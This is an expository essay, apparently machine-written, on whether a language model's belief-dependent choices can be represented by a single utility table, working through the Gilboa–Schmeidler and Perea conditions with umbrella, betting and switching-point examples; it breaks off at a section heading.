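# Whether a language model's belief-dependent choices can be represented by a single utility function

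## Why choices change with beliefs, and what one utility function would have to do

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices follow from its beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard though contested view is that these together settle what the agent does. A choice can therefore change because the agent's goals changed, or because its beliefs changed while its goals stayed the same, and someone who sees only the two choices cannot tell which. The same difficulty arises with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to prompts. A model may pick one option when the prompt puts the chance of some event at 10 percent and a different option when the prompt puts it at 60 percent. Those answers may or may not fit one stable set of goals.

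Consider a woman who decides whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose each combination of choice and weather is worth the following to her, where a higher number is better:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

If she puts the chance of rain at 10 percent, taking the umbrella is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2 on average and leaving it is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she leaves it. At 80 percent the averages are 7.6 and 2, so she takes it. Her choice switches when the chance of rain is one in three. The numbers in the table, which represent what she wants, stay the same throughout.

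### Acts, states and beliefs

Her two options are acts. A state is a way the world might be that affects how good each act is and that the act does not change (carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather). A belief is a probability distribution over the states. The expected utility of an act is the average of its row in the table, with each entry weighted by the probability of its state. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a,s) for the number in the row of act a under state s. The agent ranks act a above act b at belief p exactly when

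Σ p(s) [u(a,s) − u(b,s)] > 0,

where the sum runs over all the states. For the umbrella, with p as the chance of rain, the left-hand side is 8p − 4(1 − p), or 12p − 4, which turns positive at one third. That probability is the switching point between the two acts.

Many theories of choice under uncertainty, including Leonard Savage's (1954), start from a single ranking of acts and derive both a belief and a utility function from it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, instead start with a decision maker who has a ranking of the same acts for every probability distribution over the states. Perea (2025), in *Decision Problems*, calls such a family of rankings a conditional preference relation; a plainer name is "belief-indexed preferences". The approach comes from game theory, where a player's ranking of strategies depends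 on what the player expects the others to do. The acts are the player's own strategies, and the states are the opponents' strategies.

Each ranking in the family has to be complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c). Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires completeness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows wherever the agent must choose. On that view, a prompt that makes a model pick one of two options ensures completeness, but transitivity still has to be checked.

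With a finite number of acts, these two properties guarantee that some assignment of numbers to acts reproduces the ranking at any one belief. So there is always a utility function for the 10 percent belief and another for the 60 percent belief. The only substantive claim is that the same utilities work for both beliefs and for every belief in between.

### Three meanings of "a single utility"

The weakest version of that claim concerns one set of acts and asks for one utility table, which assigns a number to each act in each state so that the averages, weighted by belief, give the observed ranking at every belief. In the umbrella example, four numbers determine the ranking for every chance of rain, p. This restricts what the rankings can be, because the difference in expected utility between two acts is a straight line in p and can cross zero at most once. No utility table can represent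 someone who leaves the umbrella at 5 percent, takes it at 20 percent and leaves it again at 50 percent. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, reads this as a psychological assumption that the strength of the preference between two acts varies linearly with the belief. The full conditions under which a table exists are more demanding, since they must cover many acts and many states.

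In a utility table, only the differences between acts within a state are meaningful, and only up to a common scale. An ordinary utility function over lotteries is unique once one fixes a zero and a unit, much like a temperature scale, but each column of a utility table can have its own zero. Adding 2 to both entries under "Dry" turns the 6 into 8 and the 10 into 12, which leaves the difference between the acts, and so every ranking, unchanged. The original 8 and 6 in the top row therefore do not show that the woman enjoys her umbrella more in the rain.

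The stronger claim is that one outcome utility fits. An outcome utility assigns numbers to what happens to the agent, and the same outcome gets the same number in every state and under every act. Suppose the woman cares only about whether she stays dry and whether she has something to carry. Taking the umbrella then gives "dry, with an umbrella to carry" in both states, so the two entries in its row must be equal. They differ in the original table, but after the shift by 2 both are 8. Being soaked then gets 0, and being dry with free hands gets 12. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) uses the same adjustment to show that a table can appear to violate the requirement when the underlying preferences satisfy it.

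Sometimes no adjustment works. In one of Perea's examples, your discussion with a friend, Barbara, has turned sour, and you can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. You are unsure whether Barbara would have started shouting if you had stayed. Suppose slamming the door is worth 6 if she would have shouted and 2 if she would not, while leaving calmly is worth 5 and 4. Then you prefer slamming the door to leaving calmly when you think the chance that she would have shouted is above two thirds. A table fits these preferences. But if an outcome includes only what actually happened, slamming the door and leaving calmly each have a single utility, so the difference between them cannot be +1 in one state and −2 in the other.

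A less obvious failure needs three acts and four states. Each cell in the next table, adapted from Perea, shows an outcome with its utility in brackets.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | z1 (−1) | z3 (0) | z1 (1) | z4 (0) |
| Act B | z5 (0) | z2 (0) | z6 (0) | z2 (0) |
| Act C | z7 (0) | z7 (0) | z8 (0) | z8 (0) |

Outcome z1 appears with two different numbers, and shifting the columns cannot make them equal. The agent is indifferent between B and C at every belief, so z7 and z2 must be equally good (from state 2), and so must z2 and z8 (from state 4). Therefore z7 and z8 must be equally good. But comparing A with C in state 1 shows that z7 is better than z1, and comparing them in state 3 shows that z1 is better than z8, so z7 must also be strictly better than z8. No assignment of numbers to outcomes can satisfy both requirements.

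The example is instructive because this agent compares acts only by the chances they give to each outcome, which seems to be what caring only about outcomes means. Perea proves that this kind of discrepancy cannot arise with only two acts, provided that a table exists and that neither act is at least as good as the other at every belief and better at some. An experiment that offers only two acts would therefore never detect it.

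One can always make an outcome utility fit the choices by describing outcomes more finely. If slamming the door on someone who was about to shout is a different outcome from slamming it on someone who would have stayed calm, the quarrel no longer poses a problem. There is a good case for this. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* follows the economist Peter Hammond in holding that outcomes should include everything the decision maker might care about. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* instead argues against consequentialist principles as requirements of rationality, on the grounds that they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation. But finer description has no natural stopping point. If every combination of act and state counts as its own outcome, every utility table is trivially an outcome utility and the stronger claim has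 no content. Anyone testing that claim has to fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices.

That list affects the result even when nobody is trying to rescue a single utility function. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane observe in *State-dependent utilities* that the classic theorems give a unique probability and a unique utility only relative to a decision about what counts as the same outcome in every state. Often several such decisions are reasonable, and each can lead to a different "unique" answer. Gilboa and Schmeidler specify the belief from outside, which settles the probability but not the utility.

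The strongest of the three claims is that the same outcome utility holds in every context, meaning the wording, role, task and setting of the choice. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is going to a job interview, and being soaked is now worth −20 instead of 0. She takes the umbrella when 28p − 4(1 − p) is positive, so her switching point falls from one in three to one in eight. One outcome utility fits her behaviour on ordinary days and another fits it on interview days, but no single one fits both unless "soaked at an interview" counts as a separate outcome from "soaked".

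Gilboa and Schmeidler do not claim this third kind of unity. They present their utility matrix as absorbing whatever psychological and social factors come with playing that particular game, unlike a utility function derived elsewhere. A good fit within one task is therefore no evidence that the same utilities will fit another. The philosopher John Broome, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in its discussion of transitivity, would reply that if the context changes how the agent sees an option, the option's description should mention it, and otherwise the context makes no difference. This seems right as a rule for writing down one agent's preferences, but it makes it too easy to defend the claim that a model's goals are the same everywhere, because it would turn any inconsistency between contexts into a difference between outcomes.

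### Utilities that depend on the belief

So far the utilities have stayed fixed while the belief changed. But the belief could also be part of what the agent cares about. How surprised or disappointed people are, for example, depends on what they expected. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two lines of work that let utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. Psychological game theory covers players who feel guilt, want to surprise someone or want to live up to expectations. Theories of reference-dependent preference add a sense of gain or loss from comparing the result with what the agent expected.

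It matters whose belief a utility depends on. In one of their examples, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a surprise. If α is the probability Alice gives to a proposal, proposing is worth 1 − α to him and waiting is worth α, so he proposes when α is below one half. His utility depends on a belief, but the belief is Alice's. For Bob, whether Alice expects a proposal is a fact about the world that he may be unsure of, like the weather. One can therefore treat "Alice expects it" and "Alice does not" as two states and write an ordinary utility table, in which proposing is worth 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and waiting is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

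That move is not available when the utility depends on the agent's own belief, the very thing that varies from one ranking to the next. The value of act a is then Σ p(s) u(a,s,p). The probabilities enter twice, once as weights and once inside the utility, and the total need not be linear in p. Imagine someone deciding whether to enter a competition that she has a chance p of winning. Winning is worth 100. Losing is worth −200p, since the more she hoped, the more it hurts. Staying out is worth −8 at any belief. The value of entering is

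100p + (1 − p)(−200p) = 200p² − 100p,

which exceeds −8 when p is below 0.1 or above 0.4. She enters when she has almost no hope, stays out when her chances are middling, and enters again when they are good. With two switching points, her preferences fit no utility table. Yet she wants the same things at every belief: to win, and not to be let down. The absence of a table is thus not proof of unstable goals, though it does mean that the simplest method of prediction has failed.

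The utilities can be allowed to depend on the belief, but only with restrictions. If u(a,s,p) may vary with p in any way, one can give each act whatever number suits its place in the ranking at that belief, and every possible family of rankings fits. A theory of disappointment is therefore useful only if it specifies the dependence, as the term −200p does. Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest a different restriction, in which the agent distinguishes only a few levels of belief, such as expecting a thing and not expecting it. If disappointment works like that, one utility table can serve for all the beliefs within a level, and the utilities jump only at the boundary between levels.

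Belief-dependent utility is also easy to confuse with a change in how desirable a piece of news is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person looking for a flat. Learning that she will live in 200 square metres may be bad news if she believes that flats of that size are expensive and far from the centre, and good news if she does not. Her beliefs change how desirable the news is, but not how much she values space when rent and location are held fixed. A model's answer about how good some development would be could change for the same reason, without any change in what it ultimately favours.

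### What a fixed utility would allow one to predict

These definitions require only that a language model rank options, not that it want things in the way a person does. A researcher can obtain the rankings by repeatedly giving the model the same options with different probabilities in the prompt. If one table fits the rankings, choices at old beliefs constrain choices at new ones. A model that leaves the umbrella at a 20 percent chance of rain and takes it at 40 percent should leave it at 5 percent and take it at 90. These two observations don't determine what it will do between 20 and 40 percent, but further questions would narrow down the switching point. An outcome utility also allows predictions about new acts that lead to familiar outcomes. Predicting choices in a new task or role requires the strongest claim, that the utility is the same across contexts.

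The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* points to another reason to separate beliefs from goals. People tend to think that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that values cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would work out what an idealised humanity wants, relies on that difference. It replaces wrong beliefs with right ones but treats values with far more respect. Similarly, a developer who corrects a model's factual error would like to know that the correction will change the model's choices only in the ways the new facts warrant.

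The post also raises a difficulty that Vladimir Nesov had pointed out. Preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit a pair of probability functions, and one can mix those two functions until it is unclear which part is belief and which is value. Stating the probabilities in the prompt avoids this problem, because the belief no longer has to be inferred from the choices, but only if the model acts on the stated probabilities.

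## The Gilboa–Schmeidler conditions

A researcher who presents the same options to a model at many stated probabilities gets a ranking for each. In 2003 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave four conditions under which a complete family of such rankings fits a single utility table. Any agent whose choices fit a table satisfies the first three, so one clear violation of any of these rules a table out. The fourth requires the rankings to be varied enough to reconstruct the table from them.

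*Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2003) proves a similar theorem about prediction. It considers a predictor who ranks possible events by plausibility, given a memory of past cases. Under similar conditions, each past case adds a fixed amount of support to each event, and the predictor ranks events by their total support. *Second-Order Inductive Inference* (O'Callaghan, 2019) lists the axioms of this second theorem. In this theorem, a collection of past cases takes the place of a belief. For example, ten past days, three of them rainy, correspond to a 30 percent chance of rain.

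The conditions below use beliefs in place of past cases. In them, p and q are any two beliefs, and t is a number strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture tp + (1 − t)q is the belief that gives each state t times its probability under p plus 1 − t times its probability under q. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as", and ≻ means "better than".

1. Order. At every belief, a ≽ b or b ≽ a for any two acts, and if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
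2. Combination. If a ≽ b at p and at q, then a ≽ b at every mixture of p and q. If, in addition, a ≻ b at p or at q, then a ≻ b at every mixture.
3. Continuity, also called the Archimedean condition. If a ≻ b at p, then for every q there is some t for which a ≻ b at the mixture tp + (1 − t)q.
4. Diversity. For any four different acts and any strict ordering of them, some belief produces that ordering. If there are fewer than four acts, some belief produces each strict ordering of the acts there are.

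### Testing the conditions

Order can fail even when each pair of acts looks sensible on its own. Suppose a model chooses among a, b and c, and the only uncertainty is whether some event will happen. It prefers a to b when the chance of the event is above 20 percent, b to c when it is above 40 percent, and a to c when it is above 60 percent. Each pair has one switching point, so each pair on its own fits a table. But at 50 percent the model prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, which violates transitivity. Transitivity also restricts where the switch between a and c can be. Below 20 percent the model prefers c to b and b to a, so it must prefer c to a. Above 40 percent it prefers a to b and b to c, so it must prefer a to c. The switch must therefore be in the range from 20 to 40 percent.

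A model violates the combination condition if it picks a at 30 percent, b at 50 percent and a again at 70 percent, because the 50 percent belief is an equal mixture of the other two. No table fits these choices. As in the umbrella example, the average advantage of one act over another is a straight line in the probability, so it changes sign at most once.

The second sentence of the condition excludes a subtler pattern. A model might treat any chance below 40 percent as too small to matter, so that it is indifferent between a and b at those chances but prefers a at every higher chance. It is then indifferent at 10 percent and prefers a at 70 percent. A chance of 30 percent is a mixture of these two beliefs, so the condition requires the model to prefer a there as well. No table fits this pattern either, because a straight line that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere.

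One reason to accept combination is that it seems odd to choose option a whichever way a coin falls but option b before the toss. Suppose, for example, that the toss will settle which of two forecasters you should trust, one who puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and one who puts it at 70. The case is weaker for past evidence, where a mixture can carry information of its own. A later paper, *Simplicity and likelihood* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 2010), gives the example of a common disease that may cause either of two symptoms but hardly ever both, and a rare disease that often causes both. Two sightings of the same symptom point to the common disease, whichever symptom it is, while one sighting of each points to the rare disease. If there are two sightings of each symptom, combination therefore favors the common disease when the sightings are paired by symptom and the rare disease when each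 pair contains both symptoms. A 50 percent chance of rain carries no such extra information, since it will still either rain or not.

An apparent violation can also come from a badly described act. Suppose a model can answer a yes-or-no question or decline, and it answers when the chance p of "yes" is 30 percent, declines at 50 percent and answers at 70 percent. These choices fit the forbidden pattern, but "answer" covers two acts, answering "yes" and answering "no". Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0.2. Answering "yes" is then worth 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.6, and answering "no" is worth 1 − 2p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.4. A single table with three acts therefore fits all the model's choices. A reversal is evidence against a table only if the option's label refers to the same act at every belief.

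An agent with an absolute prohibition violates continuity. Suppose a model prefers a to b when the chance of a disaster is exactly zero and prefers b whenever the chance is positive, however small. Its rankings satisfy order and combination, and it prefers each act to the other under some belief. Yet no table fits, because a table that favors a at zero must also favor it at sufficiently small positive chances. The twin theorem excludes a similar kind of absolutism. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the Archimedean condition holds in the usual statistical setting as long as no single observation can completely refute a theory. A table can still imitate the prohibition closely. If a is better by 1 without a disaster and worse by a million with one, the model will choose b whenever the chance of disaster is above about one in a million.

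A woman can bet on any one of four horses for the same prize, so she ranks the bets by the horses' chances of winning. These bets satisfy diversity because some belief produces each of their 24 strict orderings. For any given ordering, one such belief assigns the horses chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in that order. If she is also offered a ticket that pays half the prize when either horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and half the prize is worth half as much to her, the ticket's value is the average of the values of the bets on those two horses. No belief can rank the ticket above both bets, so diversity fails, although a utility table still describes her preferences perfectly.

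Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the first three conditions of their 2010 theorem, which uses a weaker form of combination, as appealing properties of a reasoner. They adopt diversity only because the mathematics needs it. The same distinction makes sense here. A researcher who finds a clean violation of order, combination or continuity has learned something about the model, whereas a missing ordering may only reflect which acts the researcher listed. Perea shows that many natural decision problems lack some of the orderings.

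Voting theory uses closely related mathematics. Under a scoring rule, each ballot gives every candidate some points, and the candidates' totals determine their ranking. If two districts separately rank one candidate above another, the combined electorate must do so too. This is the combination condition with ballots in place of probabilities. The economist Azrieli notes that his own study of voting is closely related to work on such rules, and equally to Gilboa and Schmeidler's work on past cases.

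### The theorem and its geometry

Suppose there are finitely many states. If a family of rankings satisfies all four conditions, there is a utility table u such that, at every belief p, a ≽ b exactly when

Σ p(s) u(a,s) ≥ Σ p(s) u(b,s).

A second table w gives the same rankings if and only if

w(a,s) = k u(a,s) + c(s),

where k is a positive number, the same throughout, and c(s) may differ from state to state but not from act to act. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the table "almost-unique" for this reason.

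Conversely, every table yields rankings that satisfy the first three conditions. Averages are numbers, so they put the acts in order. They are linear in the probabilities, which gives combination, and they change only slightly when the probabilities do, which gives continuity. Diversity holds only if no weighted combination of up to three other rows equals or exceeds a row in every state, where the weights sum to one and some may be negative. The split ticket violates this condition because its row is half of one bet's row plus half of another's.

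The proof is easiest to follow geometrically. With two states, the possible beliefs form a line segment that runs from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. With three states, they form a triangle whose corners are the three certainties, and with four, a solid pyramid. For any two acts a and b, combination implies that the beliefs at which the agent prefers a form a region without dents or holes, as do the beliefs at which she prefers b. Two such regions can only meet along a flat boundary, which is a point on the segment, a straight line across the triangle or a plane through the pyramid. By continuity, she is indifferent on the boundary. The strict part of combination rules out a whole area of indifference between the regions.

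For three horses, the boundary between betting on horse 1 and betting on horse 2 is the line where the two horses have the same chance of winning. It runs from the corner where horse 3 is certain to win to the middle of the opposite side. The other two boundaries are similar lines from the other corners, and all three meet at the centre, where every horse has a chance of one third. They cut the triangle into six regions, one for each ordering of the bets.

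The lines meet because indifference is transitive. At the point where the boundary between a and b crosses the boundary between b and c, the agent is indifferent between a and b and between b and c. She is therefore also indifferent between a and c, so the boundary between a and c must pass through the same point.

To turn boundaries into numbers, write D(a,b) for a quantity that varies linearly with the belief, is positive where the agent prefers a to b and is zero on their boundary. If a table exists, D(a,b) is the difference between the two expected utilities. The boundary determines this quantity except for its scale, because doubling it everywhere leaves the boundary where it was. With three acts, the common crossing point and transitivity together imply that D(a,c) is a sum of positive multiples of D(a,b) and D(b,c). One can therefore choose the scales so that

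D(a,c) = D(a,b) + D(b,c),

as differences between utilities should satisfy.

Three acts are enough to compare scales. With two states, p is the probability of one of them. If a overtakes b at p = 0.2 and b overtakes c at p = 0.4, then D(a,b) is proportional to p − 0.2 and D(b,c) to p − 0.4. If a overtakes c at p = 0.25, the sum of D(a,b) and D(b,c) must be zero there, so D(a,b) has three times the slope of D(b,c). If a overtook c at p = 0.35 instead, D(a,b) would have a third of the slope of D(b,c).

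The difficulty comes with a fourth act, d, because different groups of three might give conflicting scales. Keep the scales chosen for a, b and c. For the group a, b and d, one can choose the scales of D(a,d) and D(b,d) so that D(a,d) = D(a,b) + D(b,d). For b, c and d, only the scale of D(c,d) is still free, and the most one can arrange is

D(b,d) = k D(b,c) + D(c,d)

for some positive k. If k were 2, say, the advantage of b over c would count double when one measured it by way of d, and no table could exist. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

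D(a,d) = D(a,b) + k D(b,c) + D(c,d).

The group a, c and d has not yet entered. It also makes D(a,d) a sum of positive multiples, m D(a,c) + n D(c,d), which is the same as

D(a,d) = m D(a,b) + m D(b,c) + n D(c,d).

If D(a,b), D(b,c) and D(c,d) are independent, meaning that no nontrivial combination of them cancels out at every belief, each must have the same multiple in both expressions for D(a,d). Then m = 1, k = m and n = 1, so k = 1 and the scales agree.

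Diversity ensures that the three quantities are independent. Every pattern of signs for them corresponds to some ordering of the four acts, and diversity guarantees a belief that produces each ordering. For example, the ordering a, c, b, d makes D(a,b) positive, D(b,c) negative and D(c,d) positive. If some combination of the quantities were zero at every belief, there would still be a belief at which each quantity had the same sign as its multiple, and the combination would be positive there, which is a contradiction. The condition mentions four acts because this argument uses four. Further acts add no new kind of conflict, since any clash between scales can be checked within a group of four.

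We can now build the table by entering 0 for act d in every state. For every other act, the entry in each state is the act's advantage over d when that state is certain. Because these advantages are linear in the belief, their values at certainty determine their values at every belief.

### Which comparisons a table allows

Two choices in the construction are arbitrary. The scale of the first pair corresponds to the factor k in the theorem, and the row of zeros corresponds to the constants c(s). Everything else in the table depends on the rankings.

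Neither choice changes the ratio between two differences when each difference is between acts in the same state. In the umbrella example from the first section, taking the umbrella is better by 8 in the rain and worse by 4 when it stays dry. The switching point of one in three is enough to recover the ratio, because the two differences balance at that belief only if the first is twice the second. So the table supports the claim that protection in the rain matters twice as much to this woman as the nuisance of carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

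The table does not support comparisons of one act across states, as the first section explained, or across beliefs. In the original table, going without an umbrella is worth 9 when the chance of rain is 10 percent and 2 when it is 80 percent, as if she dreaded a bad forecast. Adding 20 to both entries under "Rain" changes these values to 11 and 18, as if she welcomed a bad forecast, but leaves her choices the same. A table fitted to a model's choices therefore does not show which state the model would like to be true, or would bring about if it could.

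Comparing two tables needs similar care, because each has its own unit. On the day of the job interview, the woman's switching point falls to one in eight, so the ratio between the two differences rises from two to seven. She may mind being soaked more than usual, or she may mind carrying an umbrella less. We can't tell which from her choices between these two acts unless something else fixes a common unit for both days. Anyone who used the size of the numbers to compare the stakes for two models, or for one model in two roles, would have the same problem.

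### Why the theorem delivers a table

Outcomes do not appear in the four conditions. The theorem starts with acts, states and rankings, which do not show whether two cells of the table contain the same outcome. It therefore cannot ensure that equal outcomes get equal numbers. Getting a utility function over outcomes requires adding a list of outcomes and a further condition.

In games this omission is useful. Consider a woman who works on a joint project with a colleague, where each of them can work or slack. Her earnings, in dollars, are as follows:

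| | Colleague works | Colleague slacks |
|---|---|---|
| She works | 30 | 10 |
| She slacks | 40 | 20 |

Whatever the colleague does, she earns 10 dollars more by slacking. If we measured how much she values money, perhaps by offering her lotteries, and put those values into the cells, we would predict that she always slacks. The same is true for any utility function that increases with money. But suppose she works whenever she thinks the colleague is more likely than not to work. Her rankings then fit a table in which working is worth 1 and slacking 0 if the colleague works, and the reverse if the colleague slacks. She may like to return a favour and hate to be the only one working, and the table includes these feelings without anyone having to list or measure them.

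Gilboa and Schmeidler claim this as the advantage of deriving utility inside the game. The approach is also practical, because the player only has to rank the strategies she actually has, not lotteries over sums of money.

The method can account only for influences that depend on what she and the colleague do, so it leaves out feelings that depend on her own expectations, like the disappointment in the first section's competition example. It also assumes that a single probability distribution describes her expectations, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule is for people whose beliefs are too imprecise for that.

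### Savage's route

Savage started with only a single ranking of acts, so he had to derive beliefs as well as utilities from choices. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) describes an act in his framework as a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage derives beliefs first, by comparing bets. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, she must think rain more likely than heads. One of Savage's postulates requires such comparisons to be the same for every prize, and another lets one divide events finely enough to turn the comparisons into exact probabilities. Savage's theorem then yields one probability for each event and a utility for each consequence.

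Gaifman and Liu derive the utility of an act from these probabilities. They choose a good consequence and a bad one, then find an event such that getting the good one if the event happens, and the bad one otherwise, is exactly as attractive as the act. The probability of that event is the act's utility. (Acts better than the good consequence or worse than the bad one need a small adjustment.) This method works only if there is an event of every required probability, which a finite list of states can't provide. Gilboa and Schmeidler can use a finite list because they vary the belief instead of subdividing the events.

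Savage's method of inferring probabilities from choices assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose a taxi voucher is worth 2 to a woman if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, and she thinks the chance of rain is one third. A voucher she gets only if it rains and a voucher she gets only if it stays dry then both have an expected utility of 2/3. She is indifferent between them, so an observer who follows Savage concludes that she thinks rain is as likely as not. If everything matters twice as much to her in the rain, bets with other prizes give the same wrong answer and can't expose the mistake, because her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility.

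In Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting, she would instead rank the two vouchers at many different chances of rain. Her preference would switch at one third, which shows that a voucher matters twice as much to her in the rain. Unlike Savage's method, this works only if she really believes each stated chance of rain when she ranks the vouchers.

The two approaches also differ in what the decision maker has to imagine. Savage's requires her to rank acts that may be impossible. Gaifman and Liu focus on the constant-acts assumption, which says that for every consequence there must be an act that produces it in all states. They use Savage's example of a man who finds five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. Since a six-egg omelet is one possible consequence, the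 assumption requires an act that yields a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten, which is impossible. Gaifman and Liu prove that for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, two constant acts are enough, provided that one is better than the other. This removes the need for most of the impossible constant acts, but the decision maker must still rank many acts that nobody is in a position to choose.

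Gilboa and Schmeidler require the man to rank only his three real options, not impossible omelets. But he must rank them under every belief about the egg, from almost certainly good to almost certainly rotten, although he holds only one of these beliefs. Ranking options under hypothetical beliefs is natural for a player in a game, and for a language model it takes only a new prompt with a different number in it.

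Some approaches fall between the two. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) mentions Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), who used hypothetical preferences over hypothetical lotteries to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. Luce and Krantz (1971) and Fishburn (1973) instead enlarged the set of options to include conditional acts.

The omelet example also shows how demanding the diversity condition is. Three acts have six strict orderings. With only two states, good and rotten, there are at most three switching points, which divide the possible beliefs into at most four ranges with one ordering each, so at least two orderings never occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem therefore does not cover Savage's textbook example, even though it is easy to write down a utility table for the example.

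## When too few rankings occur: representation without the diversity condition

With two states, at most four of the six strict orderings of the three acts in the omelet problem could occur. Four acts form six pairs, so they have at most six switching points. These divide the range of beliefs into at most seven parts, so at most seven of the 24 strict orderings can occur. A researcher who asks a model about one event that either happens or doesn't therefore can't satisfy the diversity condition with more than two options.

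With three states, at most 18 of the 24 orderings of four acts can occur. The beliefs form a triangle, and the boundary between each pair of acts is a line across it. Four acts have six such boundaries, and six lines can cut a plane into at most 22 regions. But whenever two of the three boundaries among acts a, b and c cross, the third must pass through the same point, which leaves one region fewer than three separate crossings would. Four acts contain four such groups of three, so the maximum falls to 18. All 24 orderings can occur only with a fourth state. For predictions from past cases, O'Callaghan proves the matching result that a predictor who satisfies the diversity condition for four or more events must have met at least four types of case.

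A table may still exist when orderings are missing, as it did for the bets with the split ticket, but order, combination and continuity no longer guarantee one.

### A switching point in the wrong place

Suppose Ann's preferences among four acts fit the following table, where p is the chance of state 1:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| Act b | 1.2 | −1.8 | 3p − 1.8 |
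| Act c | 0.2 | −0.8 | p − 0.8 |
| Act d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Act d is safe, and the others are gambles on state 1. As p rises, a overtakes b at 0.2, c at 0.4 and d at 0.5. Act b overtakes c at 0.5 and d at 0.6, and c overtakes d at 0.8. Ann's ranking, from best to worst, therefore changes from d, c, b, a to a, b, c, d.

Beth has the same switching points, except that she starts to prefer a to d at 0.45. Her rankings are all transitive. Between 0.4 and 0.6 she ranks both a and d above b and c, so the switching point between a and d can lie anywhere in that range without creating a cycle. Each pair of acts still has a single switching point, so combination and continuity hold too.

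Yet no table fits Beth's rankings. As before, let D(a,b) be the difference in expected utility between a and b, and choose the scale so that D(a,b) = p − 0.2. Beth is indifferent between a and c at 0.4, where D(a,b) is 0.2, so D(b,c) must be −0.2 there. It must also be zero at 0.5, which makes it 2p − 1. She is indifferent between b and d at 0.6, where D(b,c) is 0.2, so D(c,d) must be −0.2 there and zero at 0.8, which makes it p − 0.8. Adding the three gives

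D(a,d) = (p − 0.2) + (2p − 1) + (p − 0.8) = 4p − 2,

which is zero at 0.5 and nowhere else. The other five switching points leave no choice about the sixth.

With two states, the switching points may not fit any utility table once there are four acts, because they then outnumber the table's free numbers. A table for four acts has eight entries, but two only set the zeros of the columns and one sets the scale, which leaves five free numbers for six switching points. With three acts, there are three free numbers and three switching points, and any transitive arrangement of the points fits some table. With ten acts, there are 17 free numbers and 45 switching points.

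Only the exact positions of Beth's switching points rule out a table for her. If we add 0.1 to both entries for act a in Ann's table, the new table produces Beth's seven rankings in the same sequence, with a overtaking b at 0.1, c at about 0.37 and d at 0.475. An experiment that recorded which rankings occur, but not where one changes to the next, would therefore miss the problem.

With three states, three acts are enough for a conflict. Suppose an agent prefers a to b when the chance of state 1 is above 20 percent, and b to c when it is above 60 percent. Neither comparison depends on how the remaining probability divides between states 2 and 3. In any table that fits them, the advantage of a over b must therefore be the same in state 2 as in state 3, and so must the advantage of b over c. The advantage of a over c is then also the same in both states. But suppose the agent prefers a to c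 when the chance of state 1 plus a tenth of the chance of state 2 exceeds 40 percent. This comparison does depend on how the remaining probability divides, so no table fits all three. Every ranking is still transitive, because the boundary between a and c lies wholly between the other two, and four of the six possible orderings occur.

### Perea's linear strength of preference

Perea keeps the rest of the Gilboa–Schmeidler framework but replaces the diversity condition with two others, "three choice linear preference intensity" and "four choice linear preference intensity". Both express his assumption that strength of preference is linear in the belief.

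Switching points show what this assumption demands. Suppose a overtakes b at x, b overtakes c at y, and a overtakes c at z. If strengths of preference are linear and add up, the preference for a over b must grow

(y − z) / (z − x)

times as fast as the preference for b over c. For Ann, the ratio is 0.1/0.2, or one half.

In a problem with three acts, the ratio must stay the same when we repeat the measurement along a parallel line of beliefs. For the agent with the tilted boundary, we raise the chance of state 1 at the expense of state 3. If state 2 is impossible, her switching points are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the ratio is 1. If state 2 has a fixed chance of 20 percent, the middle point moves to 0.38 and the ratio becomes 0.22/0.18, or about 1.2, so her strengths of preference can't both be linear.

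A fourth act lets us measure the same ratio in two ways. Beth's preference for a over b grows (0.6 − 0.45)/(0.45 − 0.2) = 0.6 times as fast as her preference for b over d when we compare the two directly. But her preference for a over b grows half as fast as her preference for b over c, which grows two thirds as fast as her preference for b over d, so the ratio calculated through c is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Ann's ratio is 1/3 both ways.

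Perea proved that, as long as no act weakly dominates another, a table exists exactly when the new conditions hold. Diversity, by contrast, is not necessary for a table to exist. The theorem covers both Ann, who has six of the 24 orderings, and the woman with the split ticket.

### What dominance hides

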